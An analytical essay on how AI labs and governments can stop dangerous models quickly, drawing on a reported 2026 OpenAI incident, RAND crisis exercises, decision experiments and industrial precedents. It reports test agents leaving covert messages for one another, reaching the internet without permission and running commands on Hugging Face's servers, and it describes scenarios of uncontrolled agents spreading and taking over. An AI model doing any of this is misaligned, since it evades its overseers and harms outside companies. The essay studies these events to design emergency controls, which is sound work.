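OpenAI took much longer to understand the problem that led to the Hugging Face break-in than to act on it. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the main dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An AI agent leaves the first unauthorised message for other agents |
| Late May | An internal team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
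| 5 July | The security team opens an incident but misses its wider meaning |
| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 19 July | An alert starts an investigation, and staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Staff connect the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the break-in |

Counting from the first message, H was 60 days, and OpenAI began stopping the tests on day 68. Detection took about two weeks. Staff began acting on the 19 July alert the same day, so convening, deciding and carrying out the decision took very little time. Understanding took almost all the remaining time, at least seven weeks.

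One team had seen the warning signs in May. But the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not realise that the agents had built themselves a message board, and treated it as an ordinary security fault. Even independent holders of the controls would not have helped, because nobody thought there was a decision to put to them. By 21 July OpenAI was briefing its safety committee regularly, but the briefings covered restrictions it had introduced after the break-in.

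Britain's AI Security Institute responded much faster to another incident involving OpenAI's models. OpenAI reported that the institute's monitors detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and that it stopped the tests and contained the activity within roughly an hour. That hour excludes any time before the monitors noticed the transfers. The institute's staff also probably had the advantage of knowing what to look for, because OpenAI had publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident a week earlier.

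### Officials rehearse a crisis

The research organisation RAND runs exercises in which officials and analysts act out an AI emergency. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario. Fifty people took part, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts. Each group of 11 to 14 spent two hours playing the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security.

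In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. The story then jumped forward a week, and players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were now spreading through computers around the world and taking over factories.

All four groups struggled to determine who was behind the attack, because the best response to one culprit would be a bad response to another. If China was responsible, players regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was to blame, they wanted China's urgent help in shutting down networks, and the United States could hardly do both. Players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical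 infrastructure.

They also had trouble carrying out decisions. Players in every group wanted to shut down the systems most at risk but doubted that the government could. It would need to know which machines were in use and get help from the companies that made and ran them, some of which were abroad. One group pointed out that the AI might already have compromised the phone and data networks the government would use to coordinate its response.

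The scenario belongs to a large series. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 hours of play. An undated RAND page, *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, reports hundreds of simulations. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues ran ten exercises about an AI-designed virus with 119 people (*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, 2026), and the players' top priority was detecting outbreaks earlier.

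Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, describe an exercise in which players had to respond to a Chinese crash programme and an American company that said it had built AGI. The players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive measures that would bypass the government's usual procedures. A real leader could exploit the same belief by exaggerating the urgency to escape a check on their power.

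Three more exercises took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France, as Afek Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. RAND's European branch ran them in 2026 with the AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers whose government had funded and publicly backed a model called FlowGPT, which criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second half, a rival published the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer was no longer enough.

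The ministers lost time arguing about whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as a crisis. They had no independent way to test FlowGPT and relied on its developer's account of the risk. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong model. The players in Europe thus had trouble with the steps that come before issuing an order. Issuing the order itself need not take long, as the US government showed in June 2026 when it gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply.

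Exercises like these are good at finding a missing plan, power or phone number, because players notice what is missing when they need it. They are much worse at showing how long a real response would take. RAND's players were already in the same room, had an expert to brief them and knew the exercise would be over in two hours. The Robot Insurgency script jumped forward a week, skipping the stage at which OpenAI lost most of its time. It also withheld the culprit's identity, so players naturally wanted to know it.

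Role-play also cannot establish how people would act if their careers or country were at stake. RAND chose many players for their knowledge of AI policy, and a real cabinet might know less. The players' doubts about selective shutdowns are more informative, because officials from several departments presumably drew on what they knew of the government's actual powers.

### Do groups need longer than individuals?

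One argument for a single decision-maker is that groups are slow. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the Federal Reserve, and the economist John Morgan believed this too, but their own experiment changed their minds. For *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (2000), they had 100 students, mostly Princeton undergraduates, draw balls from a computerised urn, both alone and in groups of five. The urn began with equal numbers of red and blue balls. At some point in the first ten draws it changed, without warning, to 70% of one colour, and the students had to say which colour it was. They earned 60 points for a right answer and lost one point for each draw after the change.

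Groups took an average of 6.60 draws to answer and individuals 6.40, a difference that could be due to chance. Groups were right 89.3% of the time and individuals 84.3%, so groups made about a third fewer mistakes. Requiring all five students to agree, instead of three, did not slow the groups significantly.

In *Leadership in Groups* (2008), Blinder and Morgan asked 252 Berkeley students to set interest rates in a simulated economy. Groups again did better than individuals, and did so without waiting for more data. Groups of eight did only slightly better than groups of four. Groups with a leader, who could break ties, did no better than groups without one. The leaders had few other powers, though, so this is weak evidence about a chief executive.

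Both experiments measured time by how much evidence people wanted before they acted, not in minutes. The students could talk for as long as they liked, and they were all present, shared the same information and wanted the same result. The experiments therefore count against the idea that groups demand more proof than individuals, but they did not measure how long it takes to get five people on the phone at night.

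The scoring also favored accuracy over speed, since a right answer was worth as much as 60 draws of delay. That weighting may suit interest rate decisions, but not the decision to stop a model that is escaping. It better fits the decision to restart a model, where a mistake can do great harm and the model can usually stay off for another day. This is another reason to require wider agreement for restarting than for stopping.

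### Knight Capital and Fukushima

In 2012 Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm, lost more than $460 million because it had no effective way to stop its own software. On 1 August, new code that the firm had installed incorrectly set off an old, defective function in the system that sent its orders to the market. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the system traded more than 397 million shares in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight's loss averaged roughly $10 million a minute. The SEC found that the firm was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

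Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the faulty router, Finance Magnates' *A Costly Error* reports, but nobody acted on them before the market opened, according to Investment Executive. The firm also had a risk-monitoring tool but had not connected it to anything that could halt trading when the firm passed its limits, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Orders therefore kept going out while technicians looked for the fault. While trying to fix it, they made matters worse by removing the new code from the servers where it was working properly.

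Staff could tell that the firm was trading far too much without understanding the fault. A switch that cut the router off from the market would have let them stop trading first and investigate afterwards. A lab likewise needs to be able to stop a model without first explaining its behaviour.

At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, stopping the emergency cooling was the dangerous choice. An earthquake and tsunami on 11 March 2011 had cut off the plant's power and normal cooling. The next evening, workers began pumping seawater into Unit 1, whose building had exploded that afternoon. An executive of the plant's owner, TEPCO, was at the prime minister's office, where officials were still discussing whether seawater might restart a nuclear reaction. He phoned the plant manager, Masao Yoshida, and told him to stop because the prime minister had not yet approved the pumping.

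TEPCO's headquarters backed the order. Yoshida quietly told a colleague to ignore what he was about to say, then ordered a halt over the video link to Tokyo, and the pumps kept running. He knew the plant and could see that the fuel needed cooling, while the people in Tokyo were waiting for a political decision.

Yoshida's defiance may have achieved less than people first thought, because TEPCO later concluded that much of the water had probably leaked into other pipes before it reached the reactor. It also left TEPCO and the government working from a false account, since they believed until late May that the pumping had stopped for almost an hour. An engineer who secretly kept a dangerous model running would be behaving in much the same way, and could be just as sincere. If everyone had accepted in advance that the plant manager had final authority over emergency cooling, Yoshida could have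 refused openly.

A lab should likewise decide before a crisis which models are unsafe to switch off suddenly, and have a replacement ready for each.

### Stops that need no decision

A rule fixed in advance can remove the need to convene and decide. On American stock exchanges, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index during most of the trading day halts all trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall halts it again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Rosenbacke and colleagues like such rules because people wrote them "when everyone was calm".

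A lab could automatically suspend any test in which a supposedly isolated model reaches the internet. OpenAI's staff saw this happen in late May, so such a rule would have stopped the tests about six weeks before the break-in, even if nobody had realised what the agents were doing. OpenAI would still have had to work out how to fix the problem, but every further test would have run into it again, making it harder to dismiss.

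Badly chosen thresholds can make a crisis worse. In January 2016 China began halting trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in share prices and closing the market for the day after a 7% fall. The two limits were so close together that investors rushed to sell before the market shut. The market closed early on two of the first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the scheme.

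False alarms are the more likely problem in a lab. If the lab runs 2,000 tests a day and the rule wrongly stops one in a thousand, staff will face two needless stops a day and may soon disable the rule. A better rule would stop only the affected test at the first alarm and stop the model everywhere at a second alarm of the same kind.

Someone who knows the threshold can also abuse it. An attacker could cross it to switch off a model that protects a network, or keep a data theft just below it. A manager could raise it the day before a risky project begins. The lab should therefore require a wait of a few days and the consent of a holder outside the company before anyone loosens the rule, but let staff tighten it at once.

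### Authority for the person on duty

Rules cannot cover every case, so somebody on the night shift needs permission to stop a model on suspicion alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to the cord on a Toyota assembly line, which any worker may pull to stop the factory without being punished. A worker who had to phone a manager first would often be too late, and would probably pull the cord less.

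The right to stop a model does little good if using it quietly ends a person's career. A chief executive could also fill the night shift with people who will not use it. The lab could reduce both risks by having someone outside management approve the duty list and review any penalty against a person who has stopped a model. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, imagine a third problem, in which worried employees do not know whom in government to contact, and propose a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency.

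Standing authority is more dangerous when it extends to using the model. Permission to "use the model to defend the company" could cover breaking into a suspected attacker's computers. The duty engineer should be free to stop anything that is safe to stop, but should use the model only for tasks the holders have approved beforehand.

### Emergency powers that run out

Some emergencies call for new uses of a model. Investigators analysing an attack, for example, may need a version without guardrails. Guardrails hindered Hugging Face's responders in July. The holders of the controls can grant such access, and it expires after a day unless they renew it. People who want to keep the power therefore have to justify it while the facts are fresh.

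Renewing emergency powers can become a habit. Under an American law of 1976, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president continues it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have continued it every year for more than four decades. A deadline also can't prevent an irreversible act on the first day, such as copying the weights to another organisation, so emergency powers should exclude handing over the model.

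Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, wrote the essay *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He proposed making a state of emergency harder to extend each time. The president could declare an emergency alone, but only for the week or two that Congress might need to vote. A simple majority could then extend it for two months. The next two months would take 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. Ackerman expected frightened legislators to approve almost anything at first. As the fear faded, a growing minority could end the emergency even if the government still had a majority. South Africa's constitution has a simpler version, in which the first extension needs a majority of the National Assembly and later ones need 60%.

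A lab could apply the idea to its five key holders. Suppose the holders judge independently, and each has a 95% chance of being convinced by a real emergency and a 50% chance of being convinced by a doubtful one.

| Votes needed to renew | Real emergency | Doubtful emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 4 of 5 | 98% | 19% |
| 5 of 5 | 77% | 3% |

Requiring four votes instead of three blocks most doubtful renewals and very few justified ones. Requiring all five would end the powers in almost a quarter of real emergencies, so a lab with so few holders should require four. These figures are too favourable if all five holders receive the same misleading briefing.

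A leader determined to keep the powers could get around the rule by replacing the holders who vote against him, or by letting the emergency lapse and declaring a new one the next morning, which would bring the requirement back down to three votes. The lab can prevent both by freezing the panel's membership during an emergency and applying the renewal requirement to any new declaration about the same events. The opposite risk is that two captured holders out of five could end powers the investigators still need.

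Requiring a larger majority for each renewal suits the power to use a model, but it would be dangerous for a lab's own decision to stop one. If keeping a model off took four votes, two holders could bring it back by refusing to renew the stop. The model should stay off until enough holders agree to restart it. When a government's stop order expires, the model should not switch back on automatically, and the lab's holders should decide whether to restart it.

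### A timetable for one night

Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, a model in a sealed test connects to another company's computer. Five people hold the model's controls, two of them from outside the lab.

| Time since the alarm | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | An automatic rule | Suspends the test and saves the logs |
| 15 minutes | The engineer on duty | Looks for similar traffic elsewhere and, if in doubt, stops every copy of the model |
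| 30 minutes | The engineer | Sends the same evidence to all five holders and an outside evaluator |
| 4 hours | Any three holders | Warn the other company and give investigators emergency access for a day |
| 24 hours | Reviewers who did not run the test | Report what happened and whether the stop should be wider or narrower |
| 28 hours | Any three holders | Renew the emergency access for three days, or let it end |
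| After that | Any four holders | Renew the access for a week at a time |
| Once the repair passes its tests | Four holders, including an outsider | Restart the model, with limited access at first |

The stop takes at most 15 minutes, and nobody needs to understand the problem first. The engineer cannot reverse it, so an executive who wants the model back by morning gains nothing by threatening the engineer.

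The review has to do what OpenAI failed to do between May and July. The reviewers should ask every team that runs the model whether it has seen anything similar, however minor, and they should be able to read the logs without going through the managers who ran the test. If they miss the deadline, the model stays off, because otherwise anyone who wanted it running could get it turned back on by slowing the review down. Reviewers could also stall to keep the model off, so the holders need the power to replace them.

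Two holders can still block a restart, but if the lab has chosen the tests in advance, they will have to explain why they voted against restarting a model that passed them.

These times are guesses until a lab has tested them. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and urged developers to write escalation procedures and practise them regularly. In a useful drill, the lab would set off the alarm on a Saturday night without warning the holders, and time each stage until the model was off.
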